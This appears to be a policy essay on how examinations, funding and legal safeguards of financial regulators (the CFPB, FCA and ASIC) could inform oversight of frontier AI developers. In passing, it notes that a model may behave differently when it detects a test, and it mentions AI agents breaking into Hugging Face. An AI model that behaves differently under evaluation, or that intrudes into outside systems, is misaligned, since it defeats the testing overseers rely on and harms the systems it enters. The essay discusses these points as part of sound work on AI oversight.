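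Rare failures are especially hard to test for. If a model behaves safely in 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. To be as confident that it fails less than once in a million trials, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure. These figures also assume that the trials resemble real use, which may be wrong if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

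Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring rather than a single model on a single day. They also recommend that any new body state plainly that its early evaluations are provisional. Examinations are more attractive when evaluations are this uncertain, because an examiner can establish that a company skipped a test even when experts disagree about what the test would have proved.

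A company can follow good procedures and still build a dangerous model. Wells Fargo had an ethics hotline and rules against false accounts, yet its employees opened accounts without customers' permission. An examiner should therefore rerun a few of the developer's own safety tests and compare the results with what the company reported. If they don't match, the company was careless or dishonest, and the examiner can say so without deciding how dangerous the model is. Outside specialists should also run tests that the developer has not seen.

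### Access and secrecy

Outside testers need the company's consent and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the researchers had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. They could still publish useful findings, but they could not require OpenAI to show them a record it wanted to withhold.

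A legislature can remove this obstacle by giving examiners a right to see records, question staff and use unreleased models, with daily fines for refusal. The law should also cover companies that rent computers to developers, since their billing records would reveal a training run that a developer had not mentioned. Making sure that examiners know what to ask for is harder. A developer produces far more data than anyone can read, and an examiner who asks for the wrong log may never hear about the right one. Letting employees talk to examiners in private would help.

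Secrecy is a more serious problem in AI than in banking. A report on a bank's late fees would interest its competitors and some lawyers, but a report explaining how a model helped a tester attack a power grid could help an enemy do the same. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They also worry that officials could classify so much that the body becomes an arm of the intelligence services.

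One proposed solution is to decide in advance who sees what. The public would get a rating, the developer would get the detailed findings, and only people with security clearances would see the most dangerous technical details. A small group of intelligence officials could suggest threats to test for but would not write the tests. The rules need to be in place before the first alarming result, because officials who are already alarmed will tend to classify everything.

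### Sharing reports between states

Secrecy also makes it harder for regulators to help each other. New York, California and Illinois will each collect confidential reports from roughly the same companies. In September 2026, Narayan proposed that New York share its reports over the platform financial regulators already use, which he argues would not need new legislation. He is concerned about models that developers run internally that are more advanced than their public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

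The proposal would be cheap and could start soon. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, so California might learn of an incident from New York up to 12 days earlier. The states could also compare a developer's reports. If a company described the same incident as minor in one report and serious in another, both states would have a reason to ask questions.

Sharing reports also has risks. A report that is confidential in New York might be open to a public records request in another state, so New York would have to check each recipient's law before sending anything. Financial regulators had a related problem with legal privilege, and in 2014 Congress amended the law so that a company would not lose its privilege when the bureau shared its information with state licensing agencies. Each additional recipient is also another target for hackers. The states could reduce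 this risk by sharing the date, type and severity of an incident widely and keeping technical details with the state that received them. The reports would still be the developers' own accounts, which no examiner had checked.

### Who would do the examining?

The people best qualified to examine a frontier developer could usually earn far more by working for one. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, and writes that Congress does not pass laws allowing civil servants to earn that much. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000. Dodd-Frank let the bureau pay more than that, but still far less than $1 million.

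Governments can still hire some good people. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from leading developers, which suggests that some will accept less money for work they think important. Nguyen and colleagues propose stable careers for evaluators and scholarships in return for government service, like those the intelligence agencies offer. They also want conflict-of-interest rules, so that people do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer. An examiner who hopes to join a company may be reluctant to give it a poor rating.

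An examination also needs fewer top engineers than a testing programme. Auditors can compare dates, check approvals and interview staff, and security specialists can review who has access to the weights. Thomas would separate the people who examine companies from those who design the tests. If a team of ten needed two engineers at $1 million each and eight auditors at $200,000 each, its salaries would come to $3.6 million a year, against $10 million for a team of ten engineers. The auditors would need enough training to notice when a technical explanation made no sense. Examiners failed to notice this at Wells Fargo, even though the subject was much simpler.

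### Examination or approval before release?

Some proposals for AI would require a regulator's approval before a model is released, whereas banks never needed the bureau's approval to sell a mortgage. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release, testing them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The review would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

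Approval can stop a harm that an examination would only discover afterwards. This matters most for models with freely downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall copies other people have saved. Approval also requires the developer to show that a model is acceptable, whereas in an examination the examiner has to find the fault.

But approval requires the regulator to make a yes-or-no decision from tests that nobody fully trusts. It could delay useful products or give people false confidence in unsafe ones. Approval also gives officials another way to favour one company over another. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended through informal negotiations, which are a poor substitute for published criteria.

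A review tied to public release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, including most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Thomas would close this gap by requiring internal models to pass safety tests as well. But developers produce many experimental versions, and holding each one for 30 days would stop much of their research. Examiners could instead check a sample of the versions and the controls around all of them.

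The bureau's examinations used to take eight weeks, which is too long to fit into a 30-day review. A regulator could instead examine each developer once a year and use the results to decide how closely to review its next model. A company with a rating of 1 or 2 might get a ten-day check, while one with a 4 would have to wait the full 30 days and show that it had fixed the problems. Developers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate with examiners, since a better rating would get their models to customers almost three weeks sooner.

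## How did political opponents curb the bureau, and what held them back?

The bureau's opponents have never abolished it, but by December 2026 they had stopped most of its work against companies. Courts kept the agency open and blocked the mass dismissal of its staff because Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to do certain things. The Act does not specify how many companies to examine or which ones to sue, so judges could do little about a director who wanted to examine and sue very few.

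### The fight over the first director

Warren had set up the bureau while advising President Obama, but Senate Republicans would not accept her as its director. In July 2011 Obama nominated Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio. That December, 53 senators voted to move ahead with the nomination, seven short of the 60 they needed. The 44 Republicans who had promised to block any nominee objected to the agency's design rather than to Cordray.

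While the blockade left it without a director, the bureau could use the powers it had inherited from other regulators but not its new ones, such as supervising payday lenders. In January 2012 Obama appointed Cordray without the Senate's consent, relying on his power to fill vacancies during a recess, and the bureau began supervising nonbank lenders the next day. The Supreme Court later held that three appointments Obama had made to another agency on the same day were invalid. By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, by 66 votes to 34 in July 2013, and he had formally reapproved his earlier decisions.

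A minority of senators could block a director's confirmation and so delay part of a law they had failed to defeat. Since November 2013 a simple majority has been able to confirm a director, so the tactic now works only for a party that controls the Senate. A law creating an AI regulator could avoid the problem by giving the agency its powers on a fixed date, whether or not it has a confirmed head.

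### Mulvaney's change of course

Mick Mulvaney, who took over the bureau in November 2017, had supported a bill to abolish it when he was in Congress. He froze hiring, dropped a lawsuit against four online payday lenders and told staff that the agency would no longer "push the envelope". He also pointed out to a congressional committee that Dodd-Frank required him to appear before it but not to answer its questions. He was making the critics' argument about accountability from inside the agency. He asked Congress to take control of the bureau's budget and major rules, but it did neither.

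But Mulvaney left most of the staff in place, and in April 2018 the bureau and another regulator together fined Wells Fargo $1 billion. His changes were mostly decisions about which cases to bring and which rules to reconsider. A later director could reverse them without first rebuilding the agency.

### The shutdown of February 2025

The second Trump administration moved much faster. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), by the Federal Reserve OIG, the bureau's inspector general, describes the sequence. On 3 February 2025, two days after Chopra's dismissal, the Treasury secretary, as acting director, ordered staff to stop enforcement work unless he approved it or the law required it. Russell Vought replaced him as acting director on 7 February, stopped examinations the next day and told employees on 10 February to stop working altogether.

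Over the next three days the bureau dismissed all 182 of its probationary and fixed-term employees. It told the probationary employees that their abilities did not fit its needs, though the inspector general found no performance problems among the 182. The bureau also moved to cancel almost all of its 525 contracts. In the two weeks from 9 February, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to 1,447 full-time employees being on leave for the entire two weeks.

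One of those contracts supported the complaint database. Complaints did not reach companies from 11 to 27 February. The bureau had also ordered the responsible staff to stop working, so they did not discover the failure until 3 March. The stoppage contributed to a backlog of about 16,400 complaints that had to be forwarded by hand.

### What the opponents say

Opponents mainly complain that the bureau exceeded its powers. In a report to Congress, the bureau's current leaders called most of the lawsuits they had inherited "agency overreach". In a letter responding to the GAO, general counsel Victoria Dorfman accused earlier leaders of "indefensibly harassing regulated businesses with impunity", FedScoop reported. The same week, the inspector general found that enforcement actions under Chopra were "less than or comparable to" its benchmark monthly averages.

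That finding undermines the claim that Chopra brought an unusual number of cases, but it does not address the stronger complaint that he sued over common practices no earlier rule or court decision had identified as illegal. Even some of the bureau's defenders partly accept that complaint.

Opponents also complain that policy was unpredictable, and companies had good reason to be annoyed. Between 2020 and 2025 the bureau adopted and withdrew two different policies on what counts as an "abusive" practice. But both parties caused these reversals, and the bureau added another in 2025 when it suddenly withdrew dozens of guidance documents.

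Another objection is that the bureau duplicates the work of state regulators. A mortgage company with licences in 30 states can answer to 30 state regulators as well as the bureau. The bureau now says it will give low priority to companies where states "have and exercise ample authority". But according to the GAO, it has neither defined ample authority nor identified which companies it means. It has also stopped taking part in examinations that several states conduct together. These are one of the better ways to reduce duplication, because a company can answer several regulators at once.

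The critics' complaint about weak accountability to Congress became more convincing while they ran the agency. Dodd-Frank requires the director to appear before congressional committees twice a year. Vought first testified as acting director on 15 July 2026, more than 17 months after he took the job (Williams, 2026, *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before leaving*). Citing litigation, the bureau refused to meet the GAO's auditors for a report published that January. It answered many, but not all, of their questions for the December report.

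Still, voters had elected a president who wanted a smaller bureau. In a court filing, the CFPB (2026) defended his "prerogative to right-size agency operations in line with an important Presidential policy". Defenders reply that only Congress can abolish the bureau it created. The union and its fellow plaintiffs argued that closing it without a new law violated the separation of powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold*. Both sides can be partly right, because a president's appointee may choose priorities and cut waste but may not ignore a statute. The hard question is how small an agency can become before cutting it amounts to abolishing it.

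### *NTEU v. Vought*

The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU), which represents the bureau's staff, sued on 9 February 2025, the day before the order to stop all work. Within five days the bureau agreed to a court order that barred it from dismissing more staff or destroying records.

On 28 March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a broader injunction. She ordered the bureau to reinstate the 182 employees, barred mass dismissals and told it not to enforce the stop-work order. She warned that the administration would probably destroy the agency completely before she could decide the case.

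Judges do not normally tell an agency how many people to employ, but Dodd-Frank gave Jackson a reason to intervene because it lists duties the bureau "shall" perform. Among other things, the bureau must have a research unit, offices that help older Americans and members of the armed forces, and a complaint unit with a telephone number, a website and a database. A director can't eliminate these, so a court can ask whether the remaining staff could do the work.

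On 11 April an appeals court allowed the bureau to dismiss employees if, after a "particularized assessment", it decided that it did not need them to carry out its statutory duties. Six days later the bureau sent dismissal notices to more than 1,400 people, about 87 per cent of its staff. Mark Paoletta, then the chief legal officer, had made the assessment with two other lawyers.

| Division | Staff in April 2025 | Staff the plan would have kept |
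|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 453 | 50 |
| Enforcement | 243 | 50 |
| Research, monitoring and rules | 221 | 22 |
| Complaints and education | 148 | 20 |
| Whole bureau | 1,623 | 207 |

Twenty people probably could not have handled hundreds of thousands of complaints a month and also run the financial education programme, even with software sending most complaints to companies automatically. Jackson suspended the notices the next day to examine the assessment, and on 28 April the appeals court restored the ban on mass dismissals.

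In August a three-judge appeals panel sided with Vought, two to one. According to Law & Crime's summary, the majority held that the court lacked jurisdiction over part of the case and that the rest did not amount to a valid claim. The plaintiffs were challenging a decision to close the bureau, but no official memo recorded one. American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case* describes the issue as whether officials can shut down an agency without ever putting the plan in writing. Allowing this means a careful official could escape review by giving orders one at a time, but if it is forbidden, a judge may have to infer a hidden plan from ordinary decisions about leases and staff, and could end up supervising an agency for years.

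The full appeals court set the panel's ruling aside in December 2025 and heard the case again in February 2026. Before the court ruled, the bureau gave it a written plan to keep 556 employees and dismiss 618. The bureau argued that the plan proved it would not shut down, and asked to start the dismissals immediately. It also wanted Jackson to reconsider her injunction within 45 days. The union replied that an agency that had waited more than a year to present a plan had no emergency, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Union Opposes Trump Bid for Expedited Review of Job Cuts*.

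On 19 June 2026, in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to allow the dismissals or impose a deadline, but sent the case back so that Jackson could reconsider the injunction in light of the new plan. Four of the eleven judges would have resolved the legal questions first. The order left the injunction in force without deciding whether it was lawful. It also did not settle how far a president can shrink the bureau without Congress, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026).

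In July both sides asked Jackson to pause these proceedings, and she agreed. The pause lasts until two days after the Senate confirms a new director, or until 4 January 2027 if it has not confirmed one by 3 January. The bureau still had no confirmed director when the GAO published its report on 1 December. Mass dismissals therefore remain illegal for now, but the dispute could resume within weeks.

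### What was left of the bureau by December 2026

The GAO found that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its open examinations and dismissed or withdrawn from 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. Since adopting its new priorities, it had started one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. The bureau told the GAO that the work it ended did not match those priorities.

Examiners completed 200 examinations in 2024, before the shutdown. They started no new ones between February 2025 and at least January 2026, and the bureau scheduled 64 for 2026. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the bureau's spending on staff travel fell from about $500,000 a month to about $2,500, which is good evidence that examiners had stopped visiting companies.

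According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO Issues Initial Report Addressing CFPB Reorganization and Downsizing Efforts* (2026), the GAO earlier found that the bureau had dismissed 17 of the 34 cases that were open when Chopra left. Sixteen of those were dismissed "with prejudice", so the bureau cannot bring the same claims against those companies again. Two older cases ended in settlements that set the companies' penalties at $1 each.

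The injunction stopped the bureau's leaders, who wanted it to close, from dismissing staff, but 679 employees, almost 40 per cent of the workforce, retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. That is more than the 618 people the March 2026 plan would dismiss. The GAO says the plan would cut the workforce by 67 per cent, apparently counting from January 2025, when the bureau had about 1,700 employees. The cut would be about 53 per cent of the 1,174 employees who remained in March 2026. In May the bureau also announced that all staff would have to work in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) called the move likely to drive resignations, but the bureau has since put it on hold until a new director can review it.

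The departures also made the bureau's files less safe. An October 2026 audit found that the bureau had not promptly fixed serious security weaknesses or consistently tracked the data it held, and that staff losses had made both jobs harder (Law360, *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*). The same month, the inspector general warned that the bureau could not show it had secured computer equipment at the regional offices it had left, but the bureau's chief information officer disputed this (Bracken, 2026, *CFPB can’t say if it secured IT assets at regional offices*).

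Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee presented the GAO's findings as proof of an "assault" on the bureau that harms consumers. The findings support the claim of an assault better than the claim of harm. Nobody has yet measured how much more consumers lost because of the missing examinations and cases, and the bureau's critics would say that some of those cases should never have existed.

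### What each safeguard saved

Mandatory duties protected the parts of the bureau whose work Congress had described in detail. On 2 March 2025, with Jackson due to hold a hearing, the chief legal officer told employees that they should be doing any work the law required. The next day, the research division compared its projects with the statute, concluded that nearly all of them were mandatory, and got permission to continue within hours. Complaint handling also resumed that day. Examinations had to wait for a new strategy, calendar and set of priorities.

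Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to examine companies "on a periodic basis" but, as the inspector general notes, sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. The bureau "may" sue a company that breaks the law, but the act does not require it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court told judges to presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. The bureau might make only a token effort even on duties that judges can enforce. The inspector general says that under the 2026 plan, the bureau would perform some statutory functions "at a reduced level".

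The union was useful mainly because it could get into court quickly. Its members were about to lose their jobs, which is a clear injury, and they could testify about what managers had told them to do. By contrast, an appeals court ruled in September 2025 that 19 states and the District of Columbia had no standing to sue over the firing of probationary staff at the bureau and other agencies, although they had won an order reinstating the staff that March. But a union is better at protecting jobs than at protecting the bureau's work, since an enforcement lawyer could keep her salary while her superiors dropped every case she had prepared.

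States carried on some of the bureau's work. Dodd-Frank lets state attorneys general sue most companies for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices under federal law without waiting for the bureau, and they can also sue under their own states' laws. In March 2025 the bureau dropped a case against the operator of Zelle, a payment network, and three large banks over fraud on the network. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the operator under state law that August.

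Her case did not include the banks. Under Dodd-Frank, states can enforce the bureau's rules against national banks, but not the Act's general ban on unfair practices. So when Congress repealed the overdraft rule, both the states and the bureau lost a way to act against those banks. States also differ greatly in how many lawyers and examiners they have, and the bureau has withdrawn from joint enforcement with them.

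Private suits worked best where a law gave an individual something specific to enforce. A consumer can sue a credit reporting company over an error it refuses to correct, and three nonprofits won one of the rulings that required Vought to request money. But consumers cannot sue under Dodd-Frank's ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Arbitration clauses also stop many of them from suing as a group.

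None of these safeguards could make the bureau look for problems it did not want to find. A state or a borrower can take over a lawsuit once the facts are known, but if a federal examination is cancelled, those facts may never be discovered. Court orders also could not bring back the experienced staff who had left.

### How the same attacks would work on an AI office

Opponents used five methods against the bureau: replacing its leader, stopping its work, removing its staff, dropping its cases and cutting its funding. New York's AI office, DIGIT, would be easier to disable than the bureau in most of these ways.

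| Method | How fast it worked on the bureau | How fast it could work on DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the leader | One day | One day, because the governor can dismiss the department's head at will |
| Stopping work | Nine days after Chopra's dismissal | Days |
| Removing staff | Three days for 182 people, then blocked by courts | Days, by reassigning a few people |
| Dropping cases | Half of the open cases within about seven months | Only if the attorney general agrees |
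| Cutting money | About five months, by act of Congress | At the next yearly state budget |

New York's best protection is that enforcement belongs to the attorney general rather than to DIGIT. A governor who wanted to help a developer could empty DIGIT of staff but could not drop the attorney general's lawsuit. New cases would be harder to bring, though, because the attorney general would still depend on DIGIT for incident reports and technical advice.

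A small AI oversight body would be more vulnerable to the other methods than the bureau was. The bureau lost almost 40 per cent of its staff and still had about 1,000 people. An office of five would lose the same share if two engineers resigned, and those two might be the only people who understood its files. Instead of a mass dismissal, which a court could block, opponents could announce a move to another city, as the bureau's leaders did, and wait for staff to accept better offers from AI companies.

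Courts may also be too slow. Jackson's main injunction came 46 days after the order to stop all work. A borrower whose complaint waits that long can still get her money back, but an AI developer may release a new model in that time. If an AI office's reporting system failed as the bureau's complaint system did, an incident report sent on the first day would sit unread for 20 days, even if the developer had met New York's 72-hour deadline. The law could reduce this risk at little expense by requiring that every report be copied automatically to the attorney general.

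Mandatory duties would help an AI office more if they included numbers and dates. A judge can tell whether an office has examined every large developer once in a calendar year, but not whether it has examined them "periodically" enough. The duties should be few, because a detailed list of required tests would soon be out of date and staff would still have to run them.

Someone also has to be able to sue to enforce a legal duty. A person who sued because they feared an AI disaster would probably fail in federal court, which requires a concrete injury. A duty to publish each developer's rating would be easier to enforce, because the Supreme Court has accepted that not getting information the law entitles you to can be an injury. New York's state courts have their own rules on who can sue to make an official perform a duty.

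A federal AI law could also copy Dodd-Frank by letting state attorneys general enforce it. This would be especially valuable if Congress displaced the states' own AI laws, since states could still bring cases when a federal regulator stopped doing so. Developers would object that attorneys general might interpret the same rule differently. The law could limit that by letting the federal regulator join any state case and argue for its own interpretation, as the bureau can.

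CAISI, the federal testing institute, has much less protection than the bureau had, because a hostile administration could end its voluntary testing by making no new agreements. No company would have broken a rule, and a union might have no dismissal to challenge.

Security lapses like the bureau's would be more dangerous at an AI office, whose files would attract spies. Security staff should therefore be exempt from any order to stop work, and the law should name another agency that must take custody of the files if the office can no longer protect them.

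## How have British and Australian regulators with other designs fared?

Britain and Australia both make financial firms fund their regulator, and neither government has tried to close its regulator or cut off its income. But both regulators have been slow to confront large firms, and ministers have changed the regulators' priorities without cutting their budgets. Neither regulator has faced an attack like the one on the bureau in 2025, so their survival is weaker evidence of strong design than it might seem.

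### How firms pay for the Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has overseen how British financial firms behave since 2013. It writes rules, supervises firms and brings enforcement cases, as the bureau was meant to, but it also covers investments and financial markets. Its board sets a budget each year without a vote in Parliament, and the FCA consults firms on the fees before collecting them.

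The FCA (2026) set its 2026/27 budget at £788.9 million. It divides this among groups of similar firms, and within most groups larger firms pay more. The 364 mortgage lenders and administrators owe £24.3 million in total, or just under £4 for each of the roughly 6.4 million mortgages and similar contracts they reported. A small firm with limited permission to offer credit pays a minimum of £1,100. The FCA also used £72.4 million of last year's penalties to reduce firms' bills. Because this money lowers fees and leaves the budget unchanged, the FCA cannot increase its own spending by fining more firms.

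The FCA's budget rose by only 0.7 per cent, the smallest increase in a decade according to Insurance Age's *FCA proposes 1.4% fee rise for broker block*. That is probably a cut after inflation, and no minister imposed it. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, presented low fees as part of the regulator's support for growth. This suggests that a regulator with a secure income may still limit its spending to please a government.

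The levy causes more friction when few organisations pay it. A small FCA unit oversees the professional bodies that check lawyers and accountants for money laundering. One of these bodies complained that the few largest bore a disproportionate share of the unit's costs, and frontier AI developers would surely make the same complaint.

### The board and the Consumer Duty

The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, appoints the FCA's chair, chief executive and most other directors. It can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as incapacity or serious misconduct. British courts do not object to this protection, because Parliament can restrict ministers' powers as it likes.

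The FCA's broadest rule is the Consumer Duty, which took effect for most products in July 2023. It requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", to act in good faith and to avoid causing foreseeable harm. American law mostly restricts what lenders can do to their customers, while the Duty also requires firms to take positive steps. For example, an insurer has to check that a policy is worth roughly what it costs and that the people who buy it can understand it and make a claim.

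Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty, so the Duty depends heavily on the FCA's willingness to act. McGee (2026), in *Peers told FCA is not up to standard*, reported in June that consumer advocates had told members of the House of Lords that the FCA was falling short. Advocates are likely to want more enforcement, but that October a Lords committee that had studied home and travel insurance also concluded that the regulator must go further (McGee, 2026, *House of Lords criticises the FCA, saying it ‘must go further’*).

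### An ombudsman that can order payment

A British customer whose complaint a firm has rejected can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what would be fair and reasonable. If the customer accepts the decision, the firm has to pay, up to a limit of more than £400,000 for recent cases. The American bureau has no such power. Firms fund the ombudsman through case fees and a general levy, which rose by 22.9 per cent to £86 million this year, according to Financial Institutions News (2026).

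The ombudsman's biggest test was payment protection insurance (PPI), which was supposed to cover loan repayments for borrowers who fell ill or lost their jobs. British banks sold tens of millions of policies, many of them to people who did not want one or could never have claimed on it. The charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about the market in 2005. The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, at first imposed small fines. It did not issue detailed instructions on how banks should handle complaints and review past sales until 2010, although a levy had funded it throughout.

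The banks' trade association sued, arguing that a bank that had followed the detailed sales rules could not owe compensation under the regulator's general principles. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2011, and the banks gave up. Firms eventually paid about £38 billion, and the ombudsman handled roughly two million complaints. The payments, about $50 billion at the current exchange rate, were for one product, yet they are more than double the relief the American bureau counts for everything it did up to 2024. The total also reflects the regulator's failure to act earlier, when firms would have had much less to repay.

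### Car loans and the cost of calculating redress

The second large case concerns commission on car loans. Lenders paid car dealers for bringing in borrowers, and some let the dealer raise a customer's interest rate to earn more commission. The FCA banned that arrangement in 2021. In August 2025 the Supreme Court rejected most of the borrowers' legal arguments, but held that one borrower, Marcus Johnson, had been treated unfairly. The undisclosed commission on his loan came to more than half of what he paid for the credit.

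In March 2026, the FCA (2026) created a compensation scheme for loans going back to 2007, rather than leaving millions of borrowers to complain one by one. It estimated that handling the complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion more.

| | Proposal, first estimate | Same proposal, better data | Final scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible agreements | 14.2 million | 16.8 million | 12.1 million |
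| Average redress | £695 | £775 | £829 |
| Expected redress | £8.2 billion | £9.3 billion | £7.5 billion |
| Lenders' other costs | £2.8 billion | £2.5 billion | £1.6 billion |
| Total cost to lenders | £11 billion | £11.8 billion | £9.1 billion |

In its summary, the FCA compares the final £7.5 billion with the original £8.2 billion. On the better data, the changes it made after consulting cut expected redress by £1.8 billion. Some of these changes are reasonable, such as excluding borrowers who paid no interest. The original estimate was also based on 85 per cent of eligible borrowers taking part, while the final estimate and the recalculation of the original proposals on the better data were based on 75 per cent.

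Three car lenders and a group called Consumer Voice have challenged the FCA's motor finance compensation scheme in court. Wraight's (2026) *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* reports that the FCA agreed with them in July 2026 to suspend parts of the scheme, and that the hearing will run until 3 March 2027. The tribunal told the FCA to disclose more about its calculations, according to Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*. On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put some loans in the wrong category. It expects the mistake to change average compensation by less than £10 per agreement. It has also told firms to keep planning for the possibility that there will be no scheme.

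### How ministers redirect a regulator

In 2023 Parliament gave the FCA a secondary objective, to support the economy's growth and international competitiveness. Consumer protection still ranks higher in law, but the objective gives ministers a standing reason to ask what the FCA has done for growth. In December 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked regulators for ideas to support growth, and the FCA replied in January 2025 with about 50. It soon stopped expecting each firm to have a board member who championed the Consumer Duty. That July the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, asked the FCA to review how the Duty affected firms that do not deal directly with the public, and the FCA promised changes.

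Ministers also influence regulators through appointments. In January 2025 they pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, because they thought it was doing too little for growth. His temporary replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business, and the authority had just gained new powers over large technology companies. Its budget and legal duties stayed the same, but the chairs of other regulators could see that ministers might remove them too.

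Government pressure can fail, as it did over car finance. The Treasury asked the Supreme Court for permission to intervene in the borrowers' case and warned against handing them a windfall. The court refused permission. The FCA later made its compensation scheme cheaper for lenders, but lenders had also lobbied for that, and there is no good evidence that ministers caused the change.

A remit letter is a formal statement of the economic policy a regulator should bear in mind. These letters can be specific. In *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), HM Treasury asks for faster changes to bank capital rules and for better access to home ownership. It sent that letter on 28 October 2026 to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (which watches for threats to the financial system), not to the FCA.

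The Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in May 2026, would go further. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026), the FCA would have to report every year on what it had done for growth, and the Treasury, instead of the FCA, would appoint the ombudsman's chair. Norman's *Peers round on Labour for ‘eliminating’ financial watchdog oversight* (2026) reports that Baroness Noakes, who chairs the Lords committee on financial regulation, complained that the Bill also removed the regulators' duty to explain themselves to parliamentary committees. If that change survives, the FCA will account for itself more to ministers and less to Parliament.

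The Bill would also narrow the ombudsman's discretion, because a firm that had complied with the FCA rules on a matter would win the case. The UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) argues that the ombudsman has sometimes acted as a "quasi-regulator", setting standards for a whole industry through individual decisions. Lenders made the same complaint about the American bureau's settlements, and it has some force. One reply in the Lords debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, was that firms would win by ticking the right boxes. How far that is true depends on the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule broad enough that a firm could tick every box and still breach it. But when a rule is unclear, the ombudsman would have to ask the FCA what it means, so pressure on the FCA would affect individual cases too.

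A new ten-year limit on complaints to the ombudsman could matter more. Banks sold most PPI before 2010, and customers could complain until August 2019, so the limit would have shut out many of them unless the FCA had made an exception. The Bill was in committee in the House of Commons in late November (UK Parliament, 2026).

A second bill, on growth, would let ministers issue statutory "steers" to regulators, City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* reports. Mondaq notes that the government's description of the bill does not specifically mention financial services. The government says regulators will keep their operational independence and must still put their core duties first, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026).

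Ministers have a fair case for some of this. Voters hold them responsible for the economy, a cautious regulator can make credit scarce, and a published letter is a more open way to influence a regulator than a phone call. But ministers ask about growth every few months, while nobody speaks up for customers who have not yet noticed that a product is bad. In *Why the new chancellor must rebalance growth and consumer protection* (2026), James Daley of the research group Fairer Finance asks the new chancellor, John Healey, to correct the balance.

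### Australia's levy and the Hayne inquiry

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices companies, markets and consumer finance. It used to depend on the ordinary government budget, and in 2014 the government cut about A$120 million from its funding over five years. Since 2017 firms have paid for most of its regulatory work. Parliament still votes on ASIC's budget first, and the government then recovers the cost from industry, so the levy does more to spare taxpayers the expense than to protect ASIC from budget cuts.

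ASIC bills each part of the industry for the cost of regulating it, including court cases. After ASIC began suing more often, the charge for each financial adviser who gave personal advice to ordinary customers rose in a year from A$1,142 to A$2,426. Advisers who had done nothing wrong were paying for cases against large banks that had since left the business. In 2021 the government cut the charge back to A$1,142 for two years.

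ASIC went to court more often because of a public inquiry. Kenneth Hayne, a retired judge of Australia's highest court, led a royal commission into misconduct by banks and other financial firms. It heard that banks and the wealth manager AMP had charged customers, some of them dead, for financial advice they never received. By the end of 2022, six large institutions had paid or offered A$4.7 billion in compensation for these charges and for bad advice.

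ASIC had known about much of the misconduct and had negotiated with the firms. Hayne's interim report in 2018 found that ASIC's first question seemed to be "How can this be resolved by agreement?" ASIC rarely took a large firm to court, and the penalties it could impose by itself were trivial to a big bank. In his final report, in February 2019, Hayne told ASIC to start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences. He also wanted enforcement staff separated from those who dealt with firms day to day, since officials who need a bank's continuing cooperation have a reason not to sue it.

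This is weaker evidence about levies than it looks, because most of the negotiating Hayne examined happened while ASIC still depended on an insecure yearly budget. The British record on PPI is a better example of a regulator being timid despite secure funding.

### Did the change last?

ASIC adopted the slogan "why not litigate?", set up a separate enforcement office and received more money. Parliament raised the maximum penalties sharply. But ASIC soon lost a well-known case against the bank Westpac over how it checked what borrowers could afford, and in August 2021 the government issued a new statement of expectations asking ASIC to support the recovery from the pandemic. Under a new chair, ASIC dropped the slogan less than three years after adopting it.

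The court cases continued. In 2022 a judge ordered Westpac to pay A$113 million in six cases, including one over advice fees charged to dead customers. In September 2025 another large bank, ANZ, agreed to penalties of A$240 million. A Senate committee nonetheless concluded in 2024 that ASIC had failed and should be split up, mainly because it investigated so few of the reports it received. The larger penalties and the practice of suing big banks seem to have outlasted the policy that started them, perhaps because the penalties, unlike the policy, were written into statute.

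### What carries over to AI oversight

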